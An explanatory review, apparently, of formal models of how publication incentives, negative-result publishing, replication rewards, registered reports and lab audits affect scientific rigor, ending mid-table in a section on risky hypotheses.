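Stewart and Plotkin recommend that fields develop theory that lets labs, with some effort, distinguish strong hypotheses from weak ones. They advise against relying on replication alone, although it can help when theory is also available. Reformers, they argue, should expect remedies to differ between fields, depending on whether methods or theory are weaker. They also warn that no field should consider itself safe, because it always remains possible for its labs to become careless.

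Wu and colleagues, one of whom helped create the 2016 model, accept the main result. They write that investment in theory can change the outcome from bad science to good under a wide range of conditions, and they list it among the reforms worth studying empirically.

### Theories that can't tell good ideas from bad

Stewart and Plotkin argue that not all theory helps a lab choose hypotheses. A model that only repeats its own assumptions does not, and they call the effort spent on it wasted. Whether a field's theory separates likely hypotheses from unlikely ones is an empirical question, and finance offers an unusually direct test.

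*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compares trading strategies from peer-reviewed papers with strategies that a computer found by searching through data without any theory. The published strategies did no better in later years, whose returns were not used to choose either set. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (Chen, 2025) concludes that good theories are rare in this literature.

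If so, b1 is hardly above b0 in this part of finance, and Stewart and Plotkin's rigorous state would not exist there. But finance may be a hard case, because investors can trade on a published strategy until its advantage disappears, which could make a good theory look worse than it was. Chemistry doesn't have this problem, since a reaction still works however many people use it.

Chen's model also reveals that Stewart and Plotkin assume a lab chooses its hypothesis before it sees the results. In one of Chen's examples, researchers have 100 ideas and publish any whose measured quality is high enough. Measurements are noisy, so a mediocre idea can look excellent by luck. A good theory narrows the 100 ideas to the best two, while a bad theory can't rule out any.

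By a rough calculation from Chen's parameters, researchers who must commit to an idea in advance get a publication about 20% of the time with a good theory and about 4% of the time with a bad one. Publication then favors good theories, as it does in Stewart and Plotkin's model. But if researchers see the data first and then write a theory to fit, those using the good theory can still pick only from their two ideas, and they succeed about 36% of the time. Those using the bad theory can pick whichever of the 100 ideas looks best, and they succeed about 98% of the time, so selection on output would favor theories that exclude nothing.

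Chen argues that in modern economics, when readers want the single best idea, looking at a large dataset before theorizing usually improves ideas more than theorizing first does by weeding out bad theories. That argument concerns the quality of the chosen idea, and it doesn't restore the incentive that Stewart and Plotkin's argument depends on, because a lab can now get publishable hypotheses without working to find good ones.

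There is little evidence that fields with stronger theory are more resistant to careless work. In *Research “junkification” is caused by researchers, not journals*, Groome, Yong and Li (2026) speculate that they are, because strict theory makes it harder to publish arbitrary combinations of ideas. Their example is evolutionary psychology, where a hypothesis has to be tied to a plausible selection pressure, but they offer no data comparing it with other fields.

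### One kind of effort or two

The most serious weakness in Stewart and Plotkin's argument is that a single number for effort, e, controls both how well a lab chooses its hypotheses and how carefully it tests them. A lab that wants better hypotheses has to accept stricter tests. They acknowledge that the only direct benefit of effort in their model is choosing stronger hypotheses, and that its other effects all make publishing harder.

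Suppose instead that labs can set the two kinds of effort separately. A lab in the rigorous state keeps its hypothesis effort at 7 but lowers its testing effort to 3. Its hypotheses are as good as before, but its false positive rate rises from 0.047 to 0.060. Even if it saves no time, it publishes 4% more. Each further cut would increase its output again, because testing effort never adds a publication in these equations.

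When testing effort reaches its minimum, every study gives a positive result whether or not its hypothesis is true. Good hypotheses then bring the lab no extra reward, so it can also stop spending time on theory. Both kinds of effort fall to the minimum, and the rigorous state no longer exists. This collapse can happen gradually, because each small reduction in effort benefits the lab.

Effort spent choosing hypotheses and effort spent testing them may be linked in practice. The knowledge that helps a scientist choose a plausible hypothesis also helps in designing a good test of it, and a habit of skepticism probably affects both. Careless testing may also lead to worse hypotheses later, if a lab builds its theories on its own wrong findings. But labs also build on other people's findings, so a careless lab can benefit from the care of others, and some of the harm from its mistakes falls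 on them.

Economists have a general reason to expect the link to weaken under pressure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding tasks that are easy to measure can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Liu and colleagues apply this result to researchers who work on whatever gets papers accepted and neglect difficult checking. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, choosing good hypotheses raises a lab's publication count, while testing them carefully only lowers it.

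In *Impact of redefining statistical significance on P-hacking and false positive rates* (Fitzpatrick, Gorman and Trombatore, 2024), 2,000 simulated researchers copy peers who publish more. Two parts of their method evolve separately. One is effort, which sets the sample size of each study and slows the researcher down. The other is how many hypotheses a researcher tests in each experiment, which leads to a publication if at least one test is statistically significant. Like the other models discussed here, this one does not let effort on theory and effort on testing evolve separately.

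In a model where four in five hypotheses were false and each experiment could test only one, about 52% of published findings were wrong. When researchers could also change the number of tests, the figure rose to between 87.5% and 90%. Larger samples improve a researcher's chance of detecting real effects in this model, so effort brings some reward, but that didn't stop researchers from exploiting the option to run more tests. Part of the increase comes from a strict definition that counts a finding from many tests as true only if it would survive a correction for their number. Running more tests is also different from neglecting theory, so the result supports the objection only by analogy.

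Fitzpatrick and colleagues then required stronger evidence, lowering the threshold for a significant result from 0.05 to 0.005. Researchers still ran multiple tests, but they put considerably more effort into each study, and the share of wrong findings fell to about 54%.

A similar outside constraint would make Stewart and Plotkin's mechanism work even if labs could separate the two kinds of effort. If journals could hold every lab's false positive rate at 0.05, and effort on hypotheses took the same amount of time as before, a lab that chose its hypotheses carelessly would publish 0.06 findings per step, while a lab with an effort of about 8 would publish 0.21. Competition would push labs toward a single stable state from any starting point. Labs would choose their hypotheses carefully because doing so let them publish more, but they would test them carefully only because journals made them.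 A significance threshold alone can't guarantee a low false positive rate, since a lab that runs twenty tests and reports only one can meet the threshold and still have a high rate.

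## Whether publishing negative results protects rigor

If careless labs succeed because they get more positive results, journals could reduce that advantage by publishing negative results too. Smaldino and colleagues modeled this change and found that it makes little difference until journals publish nearly all negative results. In another model, from *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021), large rewards for negative results lead scientists to run smaller studies, which makes research worse.

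### Publishing more negative results in the 2019 model

Smaldino and colleagues gave each lab a single trait, its false positive rate (α). It starts at 0.05 and changes slightly whenever a new lab copies an old one. As in the 2016 model, one hypothesis in ten is true and power is 0.8. Each lab with money left runs one study per step. Journals publish every positive result and a share p of the negative ones. The share p can also represent prestige, because a negative result that is always published but counts half as much as a positive one has the same average value as one published half the time.

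The modelers tried values of p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Unless funders favored rigorous labs, careful labs could compete only when p was close to 1. The average number of publications per study shows why:

p + (1 − p) × [bW + (1 − b)α]

This number goes up with α whenever p is below 1, so selection still favors labs with more false positives. As those labs spread, there are also fewer negative results to publish. Once every test in every lab gives a positive result, the journals' policy on negative results has no effect.

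When negative results are always published (p = 1), every study earns one publication, so selection no longer favors labs with higher or lower false positive rates, and copying errors can move the rate either way.

Better peer review had a similar effect. In the model, reviewers block false positives and false negatives with probability r. When journals published no negative results, labs' own practices improved only if review was essentially perfect.

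The two reforms work better together. When a lab tests a false hypothesis, a positive result gets into print with probability 1 − r and a negative result with probability p. The lab therefore gains from avoiding false positives only if

p + r > 1

Neither reform can satisfy this condition alone, but publishing 60% of negative results and catching 60% of errors would together. The condition follows from the model's rules and fits the finding by Smaldino and colleagues that the two reforms' effects roughly add up. They doubt that review could improve that much while the reviewers are the same scientists who produce the poor work.

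In most of their simulations, the literature improved much more than the labs did. They see a danger in this, because if journals' policies keep out errors while labs' methods stay poor, anything that disrupts those policies could quickly fill the journals with bad research.

### Adding back the time that care takes

In the 2019 model, being careful takes a lab no extra time. Smaldino and colleagues left out the extra time to keep the model manageable and because it is hard to estimate, and they expected that including it would make the reforms look less effective. The table gives an idea of how much less. It applies different values of p, without peer review, to the careful lab (e = 75) and the careless lab (e = 15) that Smaldino and McElreath compared in 2016.

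| Share of negative results published (p) | Careful lab, publications per step | Careless lab, publications per step | Careless lab's lead | Its lead if care took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.199 | 155% | 108% |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.482 | 37% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.570 | 0.708 | 24% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.765 | 22% | 0% |

Publishing half of the negative results removes most of the careless lab's lead over the careful lab. But if every result earns equal credit, the careless lab still leads 0.765 to 0.625 because it finishes more studies. A lab at minimal effort would publish one paper per step, more than either lab, so effort would still fall to its minimum, as it did when journals published no negative results.

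The careful lab still publishes less than the careless one when perfect peer review is added to full publication. If all correct results are published and no incorrect ones are, the careless lab publishes 0.61 papers per step and the careful lab 0.58. The lab at minimal effort now falls far behind, at 0.38, because most of its results are wrong. Output peaks at an effort of about 24, where the false positive rate is 0.14. Selection would therefore stop well short of the collapse in the 2016 model, but labs would be less careful than they were at the start.

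### Why rewarding negative results can favor small studies

In the model by Tiokhin and colleagues, the main trait that evolves is sample size. Writing for Springer Nature Communities, Tiokhin calls the harm from rewarding negative results unexpected and attributes it to the fact that a publication earns the same reward whatever the study's statistical power. When negative results earn little, scientists have a reason to use large samples, which make a positive result more likely. But when negative results earn a lot, a small study that misses a real effect is also well rewarded, so the best strategy is to run many small studies.

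The earlier comparison of one large study with six small ones shows the size of the incentive. A fifth of hypotheses are true, and power is 0.8 in the large study and 0.2 in each small one. In the last column, every study also has a start-up time equal to the time it takes to collect the large sample.

| | One large study | Small studies in the same time, no start-up cost | Small studies in the same time, with start-up cost |
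|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 1 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Credit if only positive results count | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Credit if all results count equally | 1 | 6 | 1.7 |

Without any start-up time, small studies earn more credit under either rule, but counting all results equally raises their advantage from 2.4 times to six times. In this example, the start-up time is long enough to make the large study the better choice when only positive results count. But if a negative result earns even a tenth as much credit as a positive one, the small studies are the better choice again. If all results count equally, no start-up time can make the large study the better choice, because only the number of studies matters and small studies are always quicker.

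Research improved in the simulations when starting a new study took more time, so Tiokhin and colleagues infer that time-saving reforms, such as faster journal decisions, may encourage worse work.

The 2019 and 2021 results differ because the models make different assumptions about which labs get more negative results. In the 2019 model, careless labs report more false positives, so negative results come mostly from careful labs, and rewarding negative results helps those labs. In the 2021 model, carelessness means using a small sample, which often misses real effects. Negative results therefore come disproportionately from weaker studies, and rewarding them helps the scientists who run those studies.

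Real labs can both run small studies and analyze the data flexibly until they find something. Such a lab benefits from publication bias, but if it ran the same small studies and reported them honestly, it would benefit from ending that bias.

Equal credit for negative results would also undermine the mechanism that Stewart and Plotkin proposed, in which careful labs prosper because their better hypotheses give them more positive results. In the earlier example, with b0 = 0.01 and b1 = 0.25, the rigorous state disappears once a negative result earns more than about 27% of the credit for a positive one. Above that level, labs gain more from saving the time it takes to find good hypotheses than from finding them. In a field where theory keeps labs careful, a reform meant to reduce publication bias could therefore make them less careful.

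### How many negative results readers need

None of this justifies hiding negative results from readers. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a scientific community comes to accept a claim as fact. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule after each publication, without allowing for the missing results, until they are confident enough to accept or reject the claim.

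Suppose a claim is false, and tests of it have a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05. For a reader, a positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16 (0.8/0.05), and a negative result divides them by 4.75 (0.95/0.2), so it takes about 1.8 negative results to cancel one positive. A hundred tests give about five positive results and 95 negative ones. If journals publish all five positives but fewer than nine of the negatives, the average new paper makes readers more confident in the false claim.

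The safe publication rate for negative results is higher than this break-even point, because a chance run of positive results can lead readers to accept a false claim early. In the simulations, readers accepted many false claims when negative results were less than 20% to 30% as likely to be published as positive ones, depending on how much evidence readers required. They accepted nearly all true claims, regardless of how often journals published negative results.

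Nissen and colleagues compare this with a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies. They published only three of the 24 negative studies as negative and presented another five as positive.

Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim does not correct for unpublished negative results. If the average publication favors a false claim, readers who wait for more publications are more likely to accept it. When the false positive rate was 0.25 and negative results were less than about 30% as likely to be published as positive ones, requiring more evidence led readers to accept false claims more often.

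Negative results helped much more if they became easier to publish as a claim gained acceptance. This may already happen, because a failure to find a well-known effect is surprising and therefore interesting. When evolutionary ecologists proposed that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive and mate more successfully, the first papers all reported strong effects, and more and more negative findings appeared later.

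A publication rate of 20% to 30% is much easier to reach than the near-total publication required in the 2019 model, because the two models cover different effects of publishing. Nissen and colleagues hold labs' error rates fixed and follow what readers come to believe, so their threshold applies to the literature and not to how carefully labs work.

But the number of negative results readers need depends on labs' practices. Suppose labs let their false positive rate rise to 0.25 while readers still assume it is 0.05. A hundred tests of a false claim then give 25 positive results, and readers need to see about 44 of the 75 negative ones, or 59%, to cancel them. Above a rate of about 0.36, labs produce too few negative results to cancel the positive ones, even if journals publish them all. At the end point of the 2016 model, where the rate is 0.67, a hundred tests would give only 33 negative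 results, and readers would need about 119.

### The argument for selective publication

Some researchers have argued that publishing everything is wasteful. In *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, de Winter and Happee (2013) simulated many studies of the same effect, each with 50 subjects. They compared publishing every study with publishing only those whose results differed significantly from the average of the papers already in print. Individual papers were less reliable under the selective policy, and early ones swung between extremes, but the average soon settled near the true value. Forty selectively published papers gave as accurate an average as 68 papers published without selection, which saves reviewers and readers some of their limited time.

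van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, reran the simulation and objected that it counts papers while ignoring the cost of the research. Scientists had to run 704 studies, on average, to get 40 that journals would publish. The original simulation supports the objection, because an average of all 704 studies was about three times as accurate as the average of the 40.

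The reply adds a case in which the true effect is zero and scientists stop once they can rule out even a small effect. They needed about four studies when journals published everything and 114 when journals were selective. The reply also criticizes selective publication for more than doubling the standard error that a reader would calculate from the 40 papers. This criticism is weaker, since the average was still closer to the truth, but the reader can't know that and could waste time looking for reasons why the published results disagree so much.

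The case for selective publication also depends on journals comparing each new result with the current consensus. When de Winter and Happee instead modeled journals that publish any result significantly different from zero, which is closer to common practice, the average result settled about a third too high. They write that science in many fields probably doesn't correct itself the way they assumed, so they don't encourage selective publication.

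Both sides assume that every study is of the same quality, so neither considers how a publication policy affects labs. If journals printed only results that departed from the consensus, a lab with a higher false positive rate would publish more. The policy would then bring back the reward for false positives that publishing negative results is meant to remove.

In a 2015 model, Smaldino and McElreath found advantages in leaving some negative results unpublished. Nissen and colleagues suspect that most of those advantages come from a simplification in the model, where scientists judge a hypothesis only by the number of positive findings minus the number of negative ones. One negative result therefore gives the same score as three positive and four negative results. But if false positives are very rare and tests often miss real effects, a single negative result is weak evidence against the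 hypothesis, while three positives and four negatives are strong evidence for it. Ignoring some of the data can help someone who looks only at the score, but not someone who uses both counts.

### Giving credit for the quality of the test

Giving negative and positive results equal credit fails to protect rigor because it rewards researchers for the number of studies they do. Tiokhin concludes in the Springer Nature Communities article that rewarding negative results will backfire unless something controls the quality of the research. A negative result should earn credit if the test was good enough to detect an effect, and a positive result should earn credit if the test could have ruled one out.

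Registered reports are one way to get negative results published. Researchers send a journal their question, predictions and methods before collecting data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the methods can answer it. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

Tiokhin (2018), in *Improving the Reliability and Generalizability of Scientific Research*, describes how the research-game experiment on competition mentioned earlier went through this process at *Royal Society Open Science*. Before starting, the researchers fixed the maximum number of participants at 260 and set rules for excluding data. They also specified how large an effect would have to be to count as support for each prediction, and how small to count against it. When they wanted to make two minor changes to the procedure,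 they asked the editors first.

The plan included checks that the players knew they were competing and that the harder version of the game took more effort. Such checks are especially important for negative results, because an experiment that failed to create competition would also show no effect of competition. Both checks succeeded. The data supported the predictions that competition would make players gather less information and guess less accurately. The results were inconclusive on whether competition would make them work faster, and on whether it would do less damage when information took effort to get. Because the journal had already accepted the plan, the researchers had no reason to leave out the inconclusive results, as they might have been tempted to do under ordinary publication bias.

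When all results earn equal credit, the careless lab in the 2016 model comes out ahead because it finishes 22% more studies than the careful lab. If reviewers approve all of the careful lab's plans, they would have to reject more than 18% of the careless lab's to put the careful lab ahead. For the careful lab to beat a lab at minimal effort, they would have to reject more than 37.5% of that lab's plans. These figures assume that a rejected plan takes a lab as much time as a finished study. It actually takes less, because the lab hasn't collected the data yet, so reviewers would need to be somewhat stricter. Even so, they could misjudge many individual plans and still give careful labs the advantage.

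Registered reports should work best against the problem in the 2021 model, because the plan states the sample size and reviewers can use it to calculate the power. Tiokhin and colleagues add that writing such a plan also increases the effort needed to start a study. Reviewers have a harder time judging the effort that declines in the 2016 model, because some of it goes into carrying out the study. A plan can promise careful measurements, but reviewers can't watch the lab make them. Smaldino and colleagues warn that scientists may adopt the outward signs of open science without becoming more rigorous, and that rewarding those signs would then repeat the mistake of rewarding publication counts.

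## Whether rewarding replication protects rigor

Repeating a lab's studies is another way to check its work. If scientists earned credit for doing this, and labs lost credit when their findings failed to replicate, careless work might no longer give labs an advantage. Smaldino and McElreath tested this idea in a 2016 simulation with settings chosen to favor it, but labs' effort still fell to its minimum.

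### Replication in the 2016 model

When a lab in the 2016 model starts a study, it repeats a published one with probability r and otherwise tests a new hypothesis. Journals publish every replication, whatever its result, and each earns half as much credit as a new positive finding. The lab that made the original finding gains another tenth of the finding's value if the replication succeeds, but loses 100 times the finding's value if it fails.

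In one set of runs, Smaldino and McElreath fixed the replication rate r at 25% or 50%. Effort fell more slowly than without replication, but it still reached the minimum. Part of the delay probably comes from how replications are credited rather than from penalties. A replication earns the same credit whatever its result, so a lab that produces many false positives has no advantage in replications except speed. If half of all studies were replications and there were no penalties, the careless lab from the earlier comparison (e = 15) would lead the careful one (e = 75) by 49%, instead of 155%.

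The penalty looks severe enough to stop careless work. Its effect depends on what a false finding is worth to a lab on average, which, leaving out the small bonus for a successful replication, is

1 − kC(1 − a)

In the 2016 equations, extra care benefits a lab only if the expected penalty for a false finding is greater than the reward for publishing it, so kC(1 − a) has to be greater than 1. Here k is the chance that someone checks the finding while the lab that published it still exists, C is the penalty for a failed replication, and a is the checker's false positive rate, which is the chance that the checker confirms a false finding. The table gives the share of findings that other labs would have to check to meet this condition, if they check each finding at most once.

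| Checker's false positive rate (a) | C = 1 (the lab loses only the finding's credit) | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | impossible | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.20 | impossible | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.67 | impossible | 30% | 3% |
| 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Effort collapsed even when half of all studies were replications, although with a penalty of 100 and careful checkers, checking about 1% of findings should be enough to prevent this. Smaldino and McElreath say this happens because some careless labs escape every check and become the most successful, and new labs copy the most successful ones.

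The published settings suggest another reason: most checks come too late, so nearly all the penalties fall on labs that have already closed. Labs pick findings to replicate at random from the latest million papers, and a lab lasts only about 100 steps. With r at 50%, the literature reaches a million papers within the first 30,000 steps of a million-step run. After that, careful labs together carry out about 31 replications per step, so a new finding has roughly a 0.2% chance of being checked before its lab closes. At minimal effort the chance is about 0.3%, but 3% would be needed.

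A shorter simulation in the same paper supports this reading. Smaldino and McElreath followed careful and careless labs for 110 steps, with no closures and only a small literature to check. As replication became more common, careful labs could earn more on average than careless ones.

They don't recommend such harsh penalties for real scientists, because good research sometimes fails to replicate too. With power at 0.8, a fifth of replications of true findings fail. If the penalty is 100, checking findings often enough to make false ones worthless also reduces the value of true ones by about a fifth.

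### The coding error

Smaldino and McElreath also ran simulations in which the replication rate started at 1% and could evolve along with effort. The average rate rose to about 8% while effort collapsed. They concluded that selection weakly favored replication, because a replication was certain to be published.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* traced this result to a coding error. The original program made every lab replicate at the starting rate of 1%, whatever rate the lab had inherited. The inherited rate could therefore change from one generation to the next without affecting what the lab did or earned. It drifted upward only because it could not fall below zero.

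In the corrected simulation, nearly 100% of studies were replications after about 730,000 steps. This happened because of the credit rules. At the starting level of effort, a test of a new hypothesis has a 12.5% chance of a positive result, so it earns an average credit of 0.125. A replication always earns 0.5, four times as much.

But effort fell during the boom. A lab that only does replications earns 0.5 for each one, whether or not it gets the right answer, so it can earn more only by working faster. At minimal effort, it completes 60% more replications than at the starting level. Selection therefore favored labs that replicated carelessly, and careless replications are poor checks on earlier findings.

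The decline in effort eventually ended the boom. Once a new study has a better than even chance of a positive result, it earns a lab more than a replication does. This happens, by the model's formulas, when effort falls to about 3.6, where the false positive rate is 0.47. Labs then went back to new hypotheses, and the false positive rate rose to 0.67, as it had in the original.

The paper, which Smaldino and McElreath co-wrote, says that the original conclusion still holds. But the explanation changes. In 2016, replication seemed too weak to prevent the decline, but in the corrected run, rewarding replication caused the first part of that decline.

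### Replication in a field with theory

Stewart and Plotkin added replication to their model, in which careful labs choose better hypotheses. They kept the penalty of 100 but cut the credit for a replication to 0.2. Without theory to guide the choice of hypotheses, replication didn't prevent the collapse.

With theory, replication could determine whether rigor survived. In one pair of simulations, effort collapsed without replication but rose to the rigorous state when labs devoted a fixed tenth of their studies to it. The stated settings for this pair are the doubtful ones mentioned earlier, but replication also helps in the mathematical analysis. Even a fixed rate of 1% let rigor survive in fields whose methods would otherwise have been too weak to sustain it.

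Stewart and Plotkin also considered a policy in which an outside agency replicates findings and labs earn nothing for replication. More checking then enlarges the basin of attraction of the rigorous state, while a larger literature per lab shrinks it, because each finding is less likely to be checked. In the earlier example (b0 = 0.01, b1 = 0.25, θ = 25), labs had to start above an effort of 1.7 to reach the rigorous state. If the agency replicates at a rate of 0.1 and there are five published findings per lab, the threshold calculated from the equations falls to about 1.2. Replication also reduces the incentive to drop to minimum effort. A lab that did so would earn only about a quarter more than its careful rivals, down from nearly five times as much.

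The careless state remains stable because the equations give the agency the same error rates as the labs it checks. When every lab declares every hypothesis true, so does the agency, and no finding fails replication. Under the same equations, an agency that kept its own false positive rate at 0.04 could make the careless state unstable by checking slightly more than 1% of findings. A field with theory could then recover from a complete collapse.

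When labs choose how much to replicate, the mathematical analysis and the simulations give different results. In the analysis, replication always disappears if the penalty for failure is large. In the example's rigorous state, a new study earns about 0.25 on average and a replication only 0.2, so labs gain by giving up replication. In simulations of 100 labs with theory, the replication rate instead settled near 0.1, though some of that may be upward drift like that in the faulty 2016 code.

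Increasing the reward for replication could keep it going, but Stewart and Plotkin warn that this can destabilize the rigorous state. They find that high levels of replication can return a field to minimum effort. A lab that only replicates gains nothing from good hypotheses and is rewarded only for speed, as in the corrected 2016 run. At the 2016 reward of 0.5 per replication, labs in the rigorous state would get twice as much reward from replications as from new studies, and would start to switch to replication.

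### Specialists in checking

An alternative is to give replication to specialists. Romero (2018), in *Who Should Do Replication Labor?*, proposes dividing scientists into discovery researchers, who produce new findings, and confirmation researchers, whose main job is to check them. Romero wants replication to be systematic and sustainable, and the arrangement not to depend on the replications' results.

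*Publish without Bias or Perish without Replications* (Ventura, 2022) models a community of discovery researchers, who publish at a rate pN and earn credit cN per paper, and confirmation researchers, who publish at a rate pR and earn cR per paper. A new finding earns more credit than a replication, but confirmation researchers publish more often because journals accept their papers whatever the result. Scientists copy whichever type earns more credit.

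If earnings don't depend on how many people do the same work, one type takes over completely. Ventura therefore adds competition, so that each researcher's credit falls as their type becomes more common. In effect, all discovery researchers divide a fixed pool of credit, cN pN, and all confirmers divide another, cR pR. Whichever type is too rare earns more per person and grows. The population settles where each type's share of researchers equals its share of the credit:

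share of confirmers = cR pR / (cN pN + cR pR)

Suppose a new finding earns 2 and a replication earns 1, and confirmers publish one paper a year while discovery researchers publish one every two years. Each group's pool of rewards is then worth 1, so half of the researchers are confirmers. If discoveries become harder and discovery researchers publish only once every four years, the share of confirmers rises to two thirds. Ventura also lets researchers divide their time between the two. Such researchers can spread, but at equilibrium the share of all work spent on confirmation stays the same.

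Ventura's main result is that reducing publication bias increases the share of confirmers. In the model, a discovery researcher's negative result earns less credit than a positive one, say 0.5 instead of 2. In the community that is half confirmers, discovery researchers publish only positive results. If half of their papers instead report negative results, the average discovery paper earns 1.25 instead of 2, and the share of confirmers rises from 50% to about 62%.

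This result depends on a fixed number of discovery papers, so that each negative paper replaces a positive one. That could describe journals with limited space. But if journals publish negative results in addition to the positive ones, discovery researchers earn more credit in total. If journals add one negative paper for every positive one, these researchers' pool of credit grows from 1 to 1.25 and the share of confirmers falls to 44%. Giving more credit to each negative result also lowers the share. Several reforms described as reducing publication bias would therefore lower the share of confirmers in this model.

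### Do more checkers mean better work?

Ventura argues that scientists have an incentive to do high-quality research when many others are likely to check their findings. The model assumes this link rather than deriving it. Its researchers differ in the kind of work they do, but not in how carefully they do it, and a failed replication carries no penalty for the original researcher (C is zero in the formula for the value of a false finding). A false finding is therefore worth as much in a community full of confirmers as in one with none.

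In the corrected 2016 simulation, effort was falling even when nearly every study was a replication, so more replication does not always produce better work. Ventura's confirmers face the same incentive to hurry, because they earn a fixed amount per paper whatever they find. Competition between them would stop replication from taking over the field, but faster confirmers would still earn more than slower ones.

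Ventura acknowledges that the model describes how the mechanism could work and leaves it to evidence whether it does. As one test, Ventura proposes comparing how many replications appear in journals with and without registered reports, which would show whether the share of checking goes up. Testing the second step would require measuring whether original studies improve where checking is more common.

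### Correcting the literature

Replication can also help by correcting the published record, even if it doesn't make labs more careful. Romero (2016), in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, examines the idea that science approaches the truth in the long run by repeating experiments and combining the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. In Romero's simulations, the same statistical method may or may not converge on the true value, depending on social conditions, namely the resources available for experiments, the biases of experimenters, and the norms that decide what gets published.

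Bruner and Holman (2019), in *Self-correction in science*, reply that publication bias need not be fatal, because scientists can develop better ways to combine biased results. They compare several meta-analytic techniques for doing so. For this to work, they say, scientists must want to find the truth and keep improving their methods of inference and of combining data.

Both sides are discussing the accuracy of the literature, not the rigor of labs. Better meta-analysis would make labs more careful only if someone used the corrected estimates to decide which labs to reward.

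### When checking is scarce

Checking also takes time that scientists could spend on their own work. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when claims arrive faster than a community can check them. They define verification pressure, Λ, as the rate at which claims arrive times the cost of a decisive check, divided by the community's capacity for checking. The share of claims that get a real check is then

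q = min(1, 1/Λ)

If claims arrive at four times the rate the community can check them, three quarters go unchecked. Reviewers judge those by appearances, such as polished writing or small gains on a benchmark.

Under this definition, the capacity a check uses is the effort it takes divided by how decisive it is. A check that takes half the effort but is only a quarter as decisive therefore uses twice as much capacity. Quick, careless replications like those that spread in the corrected 2016 run would make a shortage of checking worse.

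Researchers in the model divide their effort between doing sound work and making the work look good. Making work look good is rewarded only when nobody checks it, so its return is (1 − q)g, where q is the chance that a claim is checked and g measures how easily appearances persuade reviewers. Sound work has diminishing returns, so the first bit of effort on it brings the largest return. If (1 − q)g is at least as large as that first return, researchers put no effort into sound work. If g is 2 and the first return is 1.5, this happens once claims arrive at four times the rate at which the community can check them.

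You et al. call this collapse a mathematical inevitability if claims multiply and imitation gets easier while checking capacity stays the same. The collapse also requires g to grow larger than the first return from sound work. With g at 1 in the same example, researchers would still do some sound work even if nobody checked anything. You et al. want AI tools to run checks and produce evidence that others can inspect, instead of predicting human reviewers' scores.

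Reviewers' capacity to check research may also shrink. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models reviewers who volunteer more time when they expect it to establish more knowledge. Researchers know how good their work is, but editors see only how ambitious it looks. As long as ambitious projects take a lot of resources, weaker researchers hesitate to imitate stronger ones. When AI reduces the resources needed, imitation gets easier, and editors have to spend scarce reviewing time telling strong work from weak.

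In Achim's model, making research easier to produce increases reviewers' time and verified knowledge only up to a point. Beyond that, it can reduce both, even if editors make the best possible decisions. It would never reduce either if editors could observe quality directly. Better methods of checking and more informative screening before review both help. The model holds researchers' care fixed, so the result concerns the supply of checking, not its effect on rigor.

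Achim cites data from a large manuscript submission system, where scientists accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years the data cover, so the total number accepted probably didn't fall. Reviewers seem to be doing about as much work as before, while journals need much more of it.

### Checks that change what labs do

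In these models, replication protects rigor only if checkers test a lab's findings often enough, and early enough that a failed replication can still hurt the lab. The checkers also have to be careful, which is hard to ensure because none of the models gives them more credit for getting the right answer.

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* avoids some of these problems by checking labs instead of single findings. It adds to the 2016 model auditors who examine the whole record of an active lab with at least 50 papers. They close the lab if its false positive rate is in the worst third. An audit also leads the lab to take more care, along with the lab it descended from and the labs descended from it.

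Without audits, only 0.2% of runs avoided the collapse in rigor. Auditing 1.35% of papers raised that share to 71%, and auditing 1.94% raised it to 95%. At first, the auditors knew each lab's errors perfectly, but adding an error of up to about 20% to their counts did no harm, because mistakes about individual papers matter less across a long record.

Most of the benefit comes from the assumption that labs improve after an audit. Without that assumption, only 0.4% of runs avoided collapse, even though auditors still closed the worst labs. With an audit every 75 steps and a third of audits ending in closure, auditors close one lab about every 225 steps, while selection on output replaces 225 labs in the same period. When labs improved but auditors closed none of them, 90% of runs avoided collapse. Real labs, however, might not improve without the threat of a serious consequence.

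When audited labs and their relatives raised their effort by 10 points instead of 5, only 9% of runs avoided collapse, because the improved labs published less and lost ground to labs that auditors had not reached. The audits prevented collapse in none of the runs where labs started at an effort of 50 instead of 75, even though labs at that effort had a false positive rate of only 0.07.

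## Whether testing riskier hypotheses helps or harms rigor

In Stewart and Plotkin's model, competition can sustain rigor because careful labs test hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Yet many people who study science complain that researchers already take too few risks. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, Rzhetsky and colleagues followed combinations of chemical names through millions of publications and found that scientists concentrate more on well-studied molecules as their field ages.

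*The Benefits of Risky Science* (Mandler, 2017) argues against this caution. A slight variation on existing work often has the highest expected value of any single project, so scientists choose it. But a new line of research can be worth more over time, because it can lead to more follow-up projects and scientists can drop the unpromising ones.

If both arguments are right, a reform that gets labs to test bolder hypotheses could remove the very thing that keeps them careful.

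### How unlikely hypotheses reward carelessness

Suppose that only positive results count and that power is 0.8. The table shows what a lab gains by letting its false positive rate (α) rise from 0.05 to 0.20.

| Base rate (b) | Positive results per 1,000 studies, α = 0.05 | Positive results per 1,000 studies, α = 0.20 | Gain from carelessness | False discovery rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
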